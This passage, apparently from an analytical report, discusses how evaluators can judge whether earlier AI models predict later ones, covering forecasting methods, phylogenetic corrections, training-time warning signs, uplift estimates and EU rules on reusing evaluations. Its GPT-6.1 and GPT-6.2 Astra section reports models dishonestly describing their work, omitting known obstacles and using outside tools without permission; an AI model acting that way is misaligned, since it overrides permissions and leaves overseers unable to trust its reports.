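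The number of attempts needs to match as well. On Google's set of 48 cybersecurity challenges, a model passed a challenge if any attempt succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 30 to 50 attempts at each challenge, and the other models had 10 to 30. A model with a 3% chance of success per attempt passes 26% of the time with 10 attempts and 78% with 50. Google also left five challenges out of the results for Gemini 2.0 Pro and warned that those results weren't directly comparable. The improvement over Gemini 2.0 may be real, but these figures don't show its exact size.

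Evaluators can sometimes reassess an old model without running it again. Schaeffer and colleagues removed apparent jumps in capability by rescoring answers they already had. An evaluator who saves every attempt can later count completed steps or look for cheating, even after the developer has withdrawn the model. Saved attempts can't show what the model would have done with better tools, so a developer who plans to withdraw a precursor should rerun it with better tools first.

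### The smallest sufficient set

To show that a model has an intermediate capability, an evaluator needs at least a measure of partial progress and two baselines. The lower baseline is chance, or a program that acts at random, and the upper is human performance with stated time and expertise. To claim that the capability has grown since the previous release, the evaluator needs a third baseline, which is the previous release rerun in the same harness with the same allowance. The evaluator also needs the base model as a baseline to claim that fine-tuning created the capability, and an unrelated model to claim that the capability is specific to one lineage.

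Suppose an evaluator runs Chat-1 and Chat-2 20 times each on a ten-step task. A program that acts at random averages 0.1 steps, and professional programmers with four hours average 9. Chat-1 succeeds at half of the steps it reaches and averages 1.0 step before failing, while Chat-2 succeeds at 80% and averages 3.6. The gap between the models' averages is about three times its standard error, so 20 attempts each are enough to show that Chat-2 is better and that both models are above chance. Counting only completed attempts would not be enough, because Chat-1 would probably have none and Chat-2 about two. If the models were equally good and had two completions between them, both would be Chat-2's about 24% of the time.

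## How well an earlier model's results predict a later model's

A precursor is useful to an evaluator only if its results help predict the later model's results. To test this, a forecaster has to predict scores that weren't used to make the forecast. A formula can closely match the scores it was fitted to and still forecast badly, especially if it has many adjustable parameters and was fitted to few models.

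### Predicting scores from similarity

Yax and colleagues ran a test of this kind with PhyloLM, which measures how often two models continue the same text in the same way. From a Hugging Face leaderboard they took open models' scores on six benchmarks: MMLU and ARC (exam questions), HellaSwag and Winogrande (common sense), TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions) and GSM8K (school mathematics). They condensed each model's similarities to the other models into 15 numbers, x₁ to x₁₅, and fitted

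predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₁x₁ + … + b₁₅x₁₅))

to about 100 models at a time. Each time they left out one whole family, then predicted the scores of that family's models.

The correlation between predicted and actual scores averaged 0.68, and the predictions explained about 48% of the variance. The correlation was positive and statistically significant on all six benchmarks. Within families it averaged 0.64, but for some combinations of family and benchmark it was close to zero or negative, sometimes because the family had very few models.

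If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a forecast that explains 48% of the variance has a typical error of about 7 points. Constant errors also don't lower the correlation. Forecasts that are 20 points too low for every model correlate perfectly with the true scores, but they could put a dangerous model below an alert threshold.

PhyloLM needs roughly a tenth as many tokens as running MMLU, so it could help screen the many public models that nobody has tested. It is less suited to predicting a company's next model. Yax and colleagues split their test data by model family rather than by release date, so a newer model could help predict an older one. They also left out closed models, because chat wrappers distort the distances between models and the companies' published scores come from different test conditions.

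### What family membership adds

The amount of computation used in training is a more direct predictor. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, studied its effect without training any models, using the results of about 100 public ones. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, so a few underlying capabilities can summarise them. In a simplified version with one capability,

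capability = a_f + b_f × log C

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(c + d × capability))

where C is the training computation. The numbers a_f and b_f differ between families, because some developers get more capability from the same computation. The numbers c and d are the same for every family.

To estimate both a_f and b_f, a forecaster needs at least two models from the family, trained with different amounts of computation. *Sloth* (Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) reduces this requirement by giving each family its own starting level but assuming that extra size and data bring the same gain in every family. In principle, one tested model is then enough to estimate a new family's starting level.

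In the example family, suppose the developer used ten times as much computation for Base-2 as for Base-1, and that in most families this adds 0.8 to the log-odds of solving a programming task. Base-1 solves 20% of the tasks, which is a log-odds of −1.39. Adding 0.8 gives −0.59, or 36%. Chat-2, the fine-tuned version of Base-2, solves 35%. If the average model with Base-1's computation solves 30%, a forecaster who ignored the family would predict 49%. A forecaster who started from Code-1, the dead end, which solves 60%, would predict 77%.

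### Why 20 related models are not 20 observations

A forecaster who learns from many models can easily overestimate how much evidence they provide. Models from one family share strengths and weaknesses, so their scores tend to be high or low together. If n scores have the same variance and every pair has the correlation ρ, they reveal as much about the general average as

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

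independent scores. With 20 models and a correlation of 0.6, this effective sample size is 20 / 12.4, or about 1.6. If the scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of their average is 7.9 points, not the 2.2 points that a forecaster would calculate by treating the models as independent. More relatives hardly help, because n_eff can never exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.7 here. Twenty models from a second, unrelated family would double it to 3.2.

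The same correlation makes a precursor useful. If a forecaster knows only the general average, the typical error for a new model is 10 points. Knowing the score of one related model reduces the error to 8 points, and knowing the scores of 20 reduces it to about 6.5. The scores of a large family therefore help somewhat in predicting its next member, but they provide very little information about models in general.

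Researchers in other fields have faced this problem too. Macklin-Cordes and Round (2022), in *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help*, trace it to 1889, when Francis Galton pointed out that societies share customs through common history and exchange. Linguists and biologists at first tried to choose unrelated samples, for example by taking only one language from each family. This discarded most of their data, and the remaining languages could still have undiscovered distant connections.

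Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, shows how much relatedness can distort a result. Across 1,182 languages, those with more speakers tend to have more distinct sounds, with a correlation of 0.39 if every language is treated as independent. When Jäger accounted for language families and for a tree of relationships within and between them, the correlation between changes in the two traits along the tree was −0.04 (95% interval −0.10 to 0.02). He attributes the remaining correlation of 0.58 between families to a common cause, probably geography combined with historical accidents.

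Correcting for descent doesn't always remove a pattern. Jäger also tested whether, among 422 languages, those that use prefixes tend to have prepositions. The correlation was 0.79 before the correction. Afterwards it was 0.73 between families and 0.35 for changes along the tree, and both intervals excluded zero.

An evaluator could make the same mistake with benchmarks. The table gives invented scores for two models from each of two companies.

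| Model | General programming | Cyberattack tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Company A, version 1 | 60 | 40 |
| Company A, version 2 | 64 | 38 |
| Company B, version 1 | 30 | 10 |
| Company B, version 2 | 34 | 8 |

Programming skill and cyberattack skill have a correlation of 0.98 across all four models, but this comes entirely from the difference between the two companies. Within each company, the second version is better at programming and slightly worse at cyberattacks, so the correlation would be a poor guide to the cyberattack skill of either company's third version.

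In 1985 the biologist Joseph Felsenstein found a way to keep all the data. Two sister species share most of their history, but any difference between them must have arisen after their lines split, and no other part of the tree shares that period. His method, independent contrasts, compares these differences:

1. For two sister species, subtract one species' value from the other's, for each trait.
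2. Divide the result by the standard deviation expected for the time since the split. In the simplest model, the expected variance is proportional to that time.
3. Give their common ancestor an average of their values, and repeat the procedure further up the tree.
4. Apply ordinary statistics to the differences.

Alan Grafen's 1989 phylogenetic regression instead builds the expected similarity of every pair of species into the error term of an ordinary regression. It also allows other assumptions about how traits change and works with an incomplete tree.

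It is unclear whether anyone has applied these corrections to AI benchmarks. Yax and colleagues took their distance measure from genetics, but their regression treats the models it learns from as independent observations. Their within-family average is based on 108 correlations that reuse the same models, so it has much less independent support than 108 separate correlations would provide.

The separate starting levels in *Sloth* are a partial correction, which may be enough for many purposes. In both of Jäger's analyses, grouping languages by family produced about 78% of the total improvement in predictive accuracy, and adding the tree produced the rest. If models behave similarly, an evaluator could get most of the benefit from correct family labels alone.

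A full correction would be harder for models than for languages because it requires branch lengths, which are unreliable for models. Distillation between companies also resembles borrowing between neighbouring languages. Macklin-Cordes and Round treat contact between languages as a separate problem that a family tree doesn't solve.

### When developers change the method

In late 2024, many developers began training models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI reports that scores on its Capabilities Index rise by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for others. Each rate is the slope of a straight line fitted only to models of that kind that set a record when they came out.

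DeepSeek's models show the change within one family. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, scored 133.1. R1, released less than four weeks later and trained from the same base model, scored 139.7. The gain of 6.6 points is more than a year's progress at the slower rate. A forecaster who knew exactly how the two models were related would still have missed this gain without knowing that DeepSeek had changed its training method.

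The first result after such a change may not look unusual. When OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024, the slower line was at 132.6, with a 90% prediction interval from about 127 to 138. o1-mini scored 136.6, which was high but within the interval. Three months later, o1 scored 142.7, well above the upper end of the interval, which was by then about 139. Epoch AI calculated this line afterwards, using models released up to February 2025, so a forecaster at the time would have had a somewhat different interval.

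The faster line's predictions are also very uncertain. For a record-setting model released in early September 2026, it predicts 165.3, with an interval from 162.0 to 170.8. That range covers more than seven months of progress at the current rate. It may still be too narrow, because ten of the 13 models used to fit the line come from OpenAI and the calculation treats the models' deviations from the line as independent.

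The 2024 break appeared in the scores only after it had happened. An evaluator who wants earlier notice has to ask the developer what changed in the training recipe, or examine the new model's internals during training.

### Warning signs during training

Gunner Howe's *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* tests whether an internal signal can show when a model is about to gain a skill. Howe tested this on induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern. If "A" was followed by "B" earlier in a text, a model with this skill predicts "B" after the next "A".

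The signal is the formation of a previous-token head, an early-layer component that attends to the token just before the current one. Induction builds on this component. Howe counts the signal as present when the component's score reaches 0.10. The skill counts as present when repetition improves the model's predictions of random text by at least 2 nats, which means the model gives the right token roughly seven times the probability.

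The signal came before the skill in seven public series of checkpoints, from five small Pythia models and two generations of OLMo. The table shows the last checkpoint before the skill appeared.

| Models | Training so far, in tokens | Signal | Improvement from repetition, in nats | Skill present by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1.07 billion | 0.37 | 0.02 | 2.1 billion |
| OLMo | 8 billion | 0.43 | 0.71 | 12 billion |
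| OLMo 2 | 1 billion | 0.22 | −0.14 | 21 billion |

These figures show the order of events but not precisely how far the signal preceded the skill. The OLMo 2 model could have acquired the skill at any point between 1 and 21 billion tokens. All five Pythia models acquired it by the same checkpoint, so they can't show whether models with an earlier signal also acquire the skill earlier.

Howe studied the timing by training 30 two-layer models on an artificial language, varying only the random seed. The signal appeared a median of 975 steps before the skill, or about 15% of the run, and the models acquired the skill in almost the same order as they showed the signal (rank correlation of 0.977). A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, so in practice it detected the skill as it appeared.

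Howe then fixed a forecast interval in advance and tested it on new runs. The skill appeared within the interval in 10 of 10 runs with a wider model and less repetition in the training text, and in 9 of 10 with a different language. But halving the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) more than doubled the number of steps between the signal and the skill, so a forecast based on a fixed number of steps would have failed. Howe instead forecast that the skill would appear at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step at which the signal appeared, so a signal at step 5,000 gives a forecast of steps 5,550 to 6,800. This forecast was correct in all five runs at another new learning rate.

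Several of the predictions he had registered beforehand were wrong:

- In the Pythia models, he underestimated both the signal's lead and the warning that training loss could give.
- He expected the signal to form even in models trained on text without repetition. It didn't.
- He expected the signal to rank the runs better than training loss did. They tied.
- He looked for a single training setting that controlled the gap between signal and skill. Learning rate and batch size (the amount of data per adjustment) both changed it.

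He had also studied grokking, in which a network suddenly learns a general rule long after memorising its training examples. Alarm thresholds fitted to one task failed on another. One signal gave 34,200 steps of warning in an early test but raised false alarms when he tried to confirm the result. A forecaster that worked well on ordinary runs no longer gave advance warning when the training procedure changed, which is when an evaluator would need it.

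Howe predicted the failure that matters most for safety tests, which is a false alarm. He designed a language in which the previous-token head is useful for a reason other than induction, and trained ten models that could not acquire induction. The signal appeared in all ten. The false alarms stopped when he also required an early improvement in the model's behaviour. An internal component can therefore form without leading to the skill an evaluator is worried about, and the evaluator needs models known to lack that skill to find out how often this happens.

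Comparison models with a skill deliberately blocked rarely exist for the most advanced systems, because a company usually trains a frontier model only once. For most dangerous capabilities, nobody knows which internal component to watch. Induction also appears very early in training. The Pythia models had it after 2.1 billion tokens, less than 0.04% of the 5.9 trillion used in the first stage of Olmo 3. Skills can also fade. The smallest Pythia model's induction score fell from 0.93 to 0.36 later in training.

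In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) tried to predict larger models' abilities from smaller models that still scored at chance. Fine-tuning on a task makes an ability emerge in weaker models than it otherwise would, so they fine-tuned small models on varying amounts of data, measured how far the point of emergence moved, and extrapolated to a model without fine-tuning. On four benchmarks where larger models were already known to have the ability, they could in some cases predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much computation would have it. The increase from Base-1 to Base-2 is tenfold, which is outside that range.

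### Estimating uplift from older human trials

For some risks, the important question is how much a model helps a person. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define harmful capability uplift as

U = performance of people with the AI / performance of people without it

If people score 20 on a task using ordinary tools and 40 with a model's help, U is 2. Measuring this takes a controlled trial, which may last months, while developers release new versions far more often. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose to estimate U from cheap benchmarks:

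U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Here BM₁ to BMₙ are benchmark scores, and researchers would estimate the coefficients β from trials of older models. Developers would use the estimated uplift for minor new versions and reserve human trials for spot checks and for models whose estimated uplift exceeds a set threshold. Each risk would need its own benchmarks, such as biology exams for biological weapons and exploit-writing tests for cyberattacks.

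Vaccaro and colleagues haven't fitted such a formula, and the data they review don't yet seem good enough to support one. The public trials they list give only nine uplift ratios, for several tasks. Seven come from Anthropic's evaluations, so they are not independent. The results are also noisy. In the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic reported an uplift of 2.1 for planning how to acquire biological weapons. A later trial of the same model on the same kind of task gave an uplift of 1.5, although the two trials may have differed in other ways.

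This noise can be larger than the difference between two models. If a model with a benchmark score of 40 has an uplift of 1.3 and one with a score of 60 has an uplift of 1.8, each benchmark point adds 0.025, and a new model with a score of 70 would have an estimated uplift of 2.05. But the two results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet differ by 0.6, as much as 24 benchmark points would add.

Even with better data, the estimate could become unreliable if people changed how they use models. Vaccaro and colleagues describe uplift as highly sensitive to users' training, the tools around the model, extra computation during use, fine-tuning and repeated practice. A formula based on trials with a chat window could therefore fail for a model that operates laboratory software on its own, even if the model's benchmark scores were ordinary.

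The formula would also stop working once models reach the top of a benchmark, because the score could no longer rise with the uplift. If ordinary search engines start to include good AI answers, the comparison group of people without the tested model performs better and U falls, although the model is no less dangerous. Where people can't do the task at all without help, U is infinite, so a regression can't use it.

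The trials use harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks, and success on a substitute may not carry over to the real task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest accepting a substitute if it explains more than 25% of the variance in results on similar tasks. At 25%, the typical prediction error would be only 13% smaller than without the substitute.

Developers could check the approach with each new trial by publishing the uplift they predict from older trials before they measure the actual uplift.

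## Deciding between a precursor, a side branch and a dead end

An evaluator can use two kinds of evidence to classify an earlier model, about descent and about prediction, and neither can replace the other. The procedure below combines the published methods described so far. It is not an established standard, and nobody has measured how often it gives the wrong answer.

1. **Name the capability.** "Programming" is too broad if the decision depends on whether a model can find security flaws.
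2. **List what the later model could have inherited.** Consider weights, data and recipe separately, and write down a possible route for each.
3. **Check the records.** Mark each route as documented, denied or undisclosed. An empty field counts as undisclosed.
4. **Test descent where access allows.** A negative result from a weight test rules out inherited weights only.
5. **Compare both models under one setup,** with the same harness, allowance and scoring rules.
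6. **Ask whether the earlier result would have predicted the later one.** Use a forecasting rule chosen before looking at the later score.
7. **State the verdict for that capability only.** Give one level of confidence for descent and another for prediction.

Step 6 needs a second forecast that ignores the earlier model, because almost any forecast looks good if the later score was easy to guess. The benefit of knowing the earlier model is then

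benefit = |y − ŷ₀| − |y − ŷ₁|

where y is the later model's score, ŷ₀ is the forecast without the earlier model and ŷ₁ is the forecast with it. A negative benefit means that the earlier model misled the forecaster.

### The procedure on the example family

Suppose an evaluator with full access asks whether Chat-1 or Code-1 was a guide to Chat-2's programming ability. In the same harness, Chat-1 solves 22 of 100 tasks, Code-1 solves 60 and Chat-2 solves 35. The forecasting rule used before adds 0.8 to the log-odds for a tenfold increase in computation. Starting from the average first-generation model, it predicts 49% for Chat-2, which is 14 points too high.

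| | Chat-1 | Code-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Documented route to Chat-2 | Answers used as training data | None, but both go back to Base-1 |
| Weights compared with Chat-2's | Independent | Independent |
| Forecast for Chat-2 | 39% | 77% |
| Error | 4 points | 42 points |
| Benefit | +10 points | −28 points |
| Verdict for programming | Precursor by data, useful guide | Side branch and dead end, misleading guide |

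The evaluator can be very confident about descent here, because the developer's records cover every route. One accurate forecast is much weaker evidence of predictive value. Suppose forecasts from useful guides come within five points 70% of the time, and forecasts from useless ones do so 20% of the time. If the evaluator starts at even odds, one success raises the probability that Chat-1 is a useful guide to 78%. Three independent successes would raise it to 98%, but results from successive pairs of models by one developer are rarely independent.

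Chat-1's score probably gave a good forecast because it reflected the ability of Base-1, whose recipe went into Base-2. The conversations Chat-1 passed on probably taught Chat-2 little about programming, and the forecast from Base-1 is 36%, which is even closer. In that case, Chat-1's score would stop being informative if the developer added programming training to the next chat model.

Code-1 is still useful for estimating what Chat-2 might be able to do after fine-tuning, which somebody else could attempt if the developer published Chat-2's weights. Code-1 would be better evidence of this than Chat-1, because it shows that fine-tuning raised a model of this kind from 20 to 60 tasks.

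### Verdicts in hindsight and in advance

An evaluator working in hindsight has both models and can carry out all seven steps, but might choose the ancestor after seeing which earlier model fits. If ten earlier models with no predictive value each have an independent 20% chance of producing a forecast within five points, at least one will do so 89% of the time. The evaluator should therefore name the earlier model and write down the forecast before testing the later one.

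In advance, there is no later model to test. A recent model without descendants may be a dead end or may only be young. DeepSeek released R1 less than four weeks after V3, but a developer can also go back to a model years later. Let d be the share of comparable models that eventually have a descendant, and S(t) the share of those parents that still have none at age t. Then

P(dead end | no descendant by age t) = (1 − d) / (1 − d + d × S(t))

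Suppose a model has a 60% chance of eventually having a descendant (d = 0.6), so the probability that it is a dead end is 40% at release. If it has no descendant after three months, and 70% of the models that eventually have one also have none by then, the probability of a dead end rises only to 49%. If it still has none after a year, when only 10% of those models have none, the probability reaches 87%.

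This calculation assumes that outsiders learn of every descendant. If developers disclose only half of them, S(t) must instead be the share of parents with no *known* descendant, which after a year is 55% rather than 10%. The probability of a dead end then falls from 87% to 55%. A long period with no known descendant is therefore only weak evidence that a closed model is a dead end.

Evaluators who can't wait have to rely on signs of what the developer intends. All of them can mislead.

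| Sign | What it suggests | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| The developer keeps the base model | Later models may inherit its weights | Storage is cheap, and plans change; the finished model may contribute nothing |
| The developer reuses the recipe | Scores may follow the earlier trend | One changed training stage can break the trend |
| The developer collects the model's answers | A later model may learn from them | Filtering may remove the capability in question |
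| The next model has the same series name | The developer is continuing the line | The name may cover a model trained from scratch |
| Outsiders fine-tune the published weights | The model already has descendants | The developer's own next model may take nothing from it |
| The developer cancels or withdraws the product | The line has ended | The base, data or recipe may survive |

### GPT-6.1 Astra

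OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release in late September. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that in internal tests the model was not honest about what it had done and used outside tools without asking permission. OpenAI will still use the same base model for future generations of GPT-6, though Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* describes this only as something OpenAI hopes to do.

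The base model of an abandoned product can therefore still be an ancestor of later models. If OpenAI starts a new model from GPT-6.1 Astra's base, Astra itself is a side branch, as Chat-1 and Code-1 are to each other. It becomes a precursor only if OpenAI also reuses its answers or the recipe used to train it from the base. OpenAI might well do so. Engadget reports that the company will look for the root cause of the faults and use reinforcement learning to reward correct behaviour, and recordings of the faulty model would be an obvious source of examples. No one has reported whether OpenAI will use them.

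The difference affects which old results an evaluator should trust. Tests of the base model would apply to the later model better than tests of the cancelled product, whose faults may have come from training that OpenAI is about to change.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the cancellation of the earlier release but does not settle whether the cancelled model and GPT-6.2 Astra share a base. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but more often left out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

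This resembles the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra, and a common base could explain the resemblance. Convergence could also explain it, because developers who reward finished work may teach unrelated models to hide what went wrong. OpenAI could test this by fine-tuning the suspected base and an unrelated one with the same rewards and checking whether both learn to hide failures. Even a clear result would apply only to this tendency and wouldn't show that GPT-6.1 Astra's capability scores predict those of GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders can't compare the scores themselves because OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra.

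Version numbers don't show whether one model is a precursor of another. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, although it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Its *Deployment safety* page lists Terra's system card as an addendum to the card for GPT-6 Astra. This indicates which earlier assessment OpenAI was adding to, but it doesn't prove that Terra and GPT-6 Astra share weights.

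GPT-6.1 Astra's base is best classified as a likely precursor of later GPT-6 models, with moderate confidence because the evidence is a stated plan. The finished GPT-6.1 Astra can't yet be classified.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's immediate predecessor to GPT-5, as their version numbers suggest. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 was probably trained with less compute. OpenAI had previously used about 100 times more compute for each whole-number generation than for the one before.

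Epoch AI attributes this to a change in training methods. Until about September 2024, most developers used roughly 100 times as much computation for general training (pre-training) as for the adaptation that follows it (post-training). New methods for training models to reason then made extra post-training far more productive. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance with the new methods by spending $20 million and $2 million. Epoch AI stresses that this tenfold saving in pre-training is a rough estimate and depends on the benchmark.

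OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose a smaller model because experiments on a large one take more time and computation, suitable training data was scarce, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. If that is right, GPT-5 probably didn't start from GPT-4.5's weights. It might still have been trained on GPT-4.5's answers, since a large model can produce training data for a smaller one. Epoch AI raises this possibility in general but doesn't claim that OpenAI did it. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card describes the training data only in broad terms.

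GPT-4.5 would have been a poor guide to how well GPT-5 would code. GPT-5 outperformed it at coding, although a forecaster who expected more computation to bring better results would have predicted a decline. Josh You of Epoch AI, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, believes OpenAI was already disappointed with GPT-4.5's coding because Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet did better.

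Pre-training still seems to have worked for GPT-4.5. The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, estimated the usual benefit of extra pre-training from eight Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights. Meta released them within eight months, so its methods had little time to improve between them. GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pre-training computation as GPT-4, and its results were on or above this trend. One developer's models may not be a reliable guide to another's, but the comparison suggests that GPT-4.5 got at least the usual benefit from pre-training and that post-training had become the cheaper way to improve.

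An evaluator can therefore be fairly confident that extrapolating from GPT-4.5's size was misleading for programming. The model's place in the family remains undetermined, because even calling it a side branch would require evidence of a common ancestor, which OpenAI hasn't disclosed. GPT-4.5 may also matter more to a later generation than to the next one. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more computation than GPT-4.5, and a developer returning to very large training runs would have reason to reuse what it learned from the last one.

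### Llama 4 and Muse Spark

Meta followed Llama 4 with Muse Spark in April 2026. Axios called it in a headline the first AI model under Alexandr Wang, who had taken charge of Meta's work on advanced models. A new name and new leadership are consistent with a fresh start, but a new team can also inherit checkpoints, data and code.

Meta published Llama 4's weights but not Muse Spark's, so outsiders can't compare the two models' weights. They can compare the models' answers, but similar answers may come from similar training data rather than descent. Outsiders could resolve most of the question if they knew whether Muse Spark started from random weights, whether any Llama model wrote or graded its training data, and how much of the Llama 4 recipe Meta reused. Without that information, calling Llama 4 a dead end is a guess about Meta's internal decisions. Strictly speaking, it would also be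 wrong if anyone else had fine-tuned the published weights.

Llama 4 Behemoth is a clear example of an unreleased model that was a precursor by data. When Meta announced the Llama 4 family in April 2025, it released Scout and Maverick and explained that it had distilled knowledge into them from Behemoth, a much larger model that was still in training. Epoch AI notes that Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's training computation without clearly outperforming the best models from competing companies. An evaluator who judged it only by that comparison would have missed that it helped train the models people could download.

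### Are language models themselves a dead end?

People also use the term "dead end" for a whole method in the dispute over whether language models are a path to human-level intelligence. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that they are not. The French magazine Alliancy reported that he repeated the claim in September 2026.

One of his arguments concerns errors. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. If every token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the model can't recover, then

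P(answer of n tokens stays on course) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per token, a 500-token answer stays correct only 0.7% of the time. LeCun also argues that text contains too little information about the physical world, and that a model trained to continue text cannot plan properly. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposes a system built around a world model, which predicts the consequences of possible actions. The world model makes these predictions in an abstract form that leaves out irrelevant detail, and the system chooses the actions with the best predicted outcome.

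The error formula assumes that mistakes are permanent. If the model detects and corrects 99% of them, the effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, and the same 500-token answer has no uncorrected mistakes 95% of the time. Reasoning models do check and revise their work, but the formula may still describe tasks on which models can't recognise their own mistakes.

A stronger reply accepts much of LeCun's criticism but denies that his conclusion follows. Developers now start from a model trained to predict text, then add images, tools, memory and training by reward. If human-level intelligence needs a world model, one might develop inside such a system or be added to it. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness is evidence that systems of this lineage can explore and plan in new environments. It is weaker evidence about LeCun's main concern, since the benchmark's games are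 small, fully digital worlds where actions have clear effects.

LeCun could answer that a system that needs so many additions supports his view. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as a language model, which both sides would have to settle before looking at results. One workable definition is a system that starts from weights trained to predict text and chooses its actions by generating tokens.

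Even if LeCun is right that language models alone are not enough for human-level AI, they need not be a dead end in the sense used for individual models. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), a paper LeCun co-wrote, shows how a language model can be combined with a video model. The researchers trained the video model on more than a million hours of video. After further training on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how a robot arm should pick up and place objects in laboratories it had not seen. They also connected it to a language model so that it could answer questions about videos. If a future human-level system combined the two approaches in this way, a language model would be one of its ancestors.

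The strongest evidence for LeCun's view would be if several generations of language-model systems stopped improving at learning unfamiliar physical tasks, despite more computation and new training methods, while a system built around a world model kept improving with a similar budget. A language-model system that learned such tasks with about as much practice as a person needs, and remembered them months later, would be the strongest evidence against it. One model's failure wouldn't settle the question. Neither would another high score on an existing benchmark, because the developer may have trained for that kind of test.

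Both sides could agree to test robots each year on household tasks that no developer has seen. The organisers would give every system the same body and the same number of practice hours. They would also have to record what each system inherited from earlier models, because a world-model system trained on a language model's output would be poor evidence that the field didn't need language models.

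## When an earlier model's evaluation may stand in for a later one's

Developers who release a new model have to decide which safety tests to run again. The Safety and Security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out rules for this in the European Union. The chapter covers only the most advanced models, those that could cause harm on a large scale. Developers must always assess four "systemic risks" from these models: attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

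The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code, published on 10 July 2025, as a voluntary tool. Companies that sign the Code can show they comply with the EU's AI Act by following it, while other companies have to show this another way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the whole Code, and xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The Commission's enforcement begins on 2 August 2026, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. It is unclear whether the Commission has challenged any company's decision to reuse an evaluation.

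### Reusing an evaluation of the same model

Signatories must carry out a full risk assessment before they release a model, and again if its risks may have changed materially. They don't have to repeat the parts of an earlier assessment of the model that are still appropriate.

It therefore matters what counts as the same model. METR quotes Commission guidelines under which everything a company develops from one large pre-training run belongs to the same model. In the example family, Base-1, Chat-1 and Code-1 would be one model, and Base-2 and Chat-2 another. Training Chat-2 on Chat-1's answers wouldn't change this, because the two come from different pre-training runs.

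A developer still can't assume that results for Chat-1 apply to Code-1. Each signatory sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. The signatory must update the report if the model's capabilities change materially, for example through further post-training, new tools or more computation during use. If it makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed version. An evaluation can therefore go out of date even if the weights stay the same. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, had different ARC-AGI-3 scores under different settings.

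### The test for two different models

A developer can also rely on an assessment of a different model, which the Code calls a safe reference model. The developer has to make this decision separately for each risk. An existing model qualifies as a reference if it meets three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has been through the full assessment, its risks were found acceptable and the AI Office has its Model Report.
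2. The developer knows enough about its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code takes this for granted for the developer's own models. For another company's model, the developer needs all the information that a full assessment would require, including the weights.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three more:

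1. After looking for risks, the developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could lead to the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on any relevant lightweight benchmark, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer may disregard a minor gain in capability that doesn't materially increase the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

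A model can meet all of these conditions without having inherited anything from the reference model, and a direct descendant of that model can fail to meet them. Similarly, a developer doesn't have to follow the Code's security rules for a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, whoever made the downloadable model.

The second condition excludes most new flagship models, because developers usually build them to outperform the last one. Under the Code, a developer therefore can't use a precursor's low score to skip external tests of a clearly more capable successor. The rule is mainly useful for smaller or cheaper models that stay within a range somebody has already assessed.

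The date in the first condition is a weak point, because a model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if nobody assessed it under the Code. Its record in public use is evidence, but only of what people did with it using the tools they had.

Samwald and colleagues seem to prevent developers from building chains of references. Without such a limit, each of ten successive models could score two points higher than the one before, and the tenth would be 20 points above the only model that had a full assessment. But a new reference must have completed the full assessment, and a model that skipped its external tests has arguably not done so. All ten models would then have to stay close to the original reference, though the Code doesn't state this outright.

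### How wide the safety margin has to be

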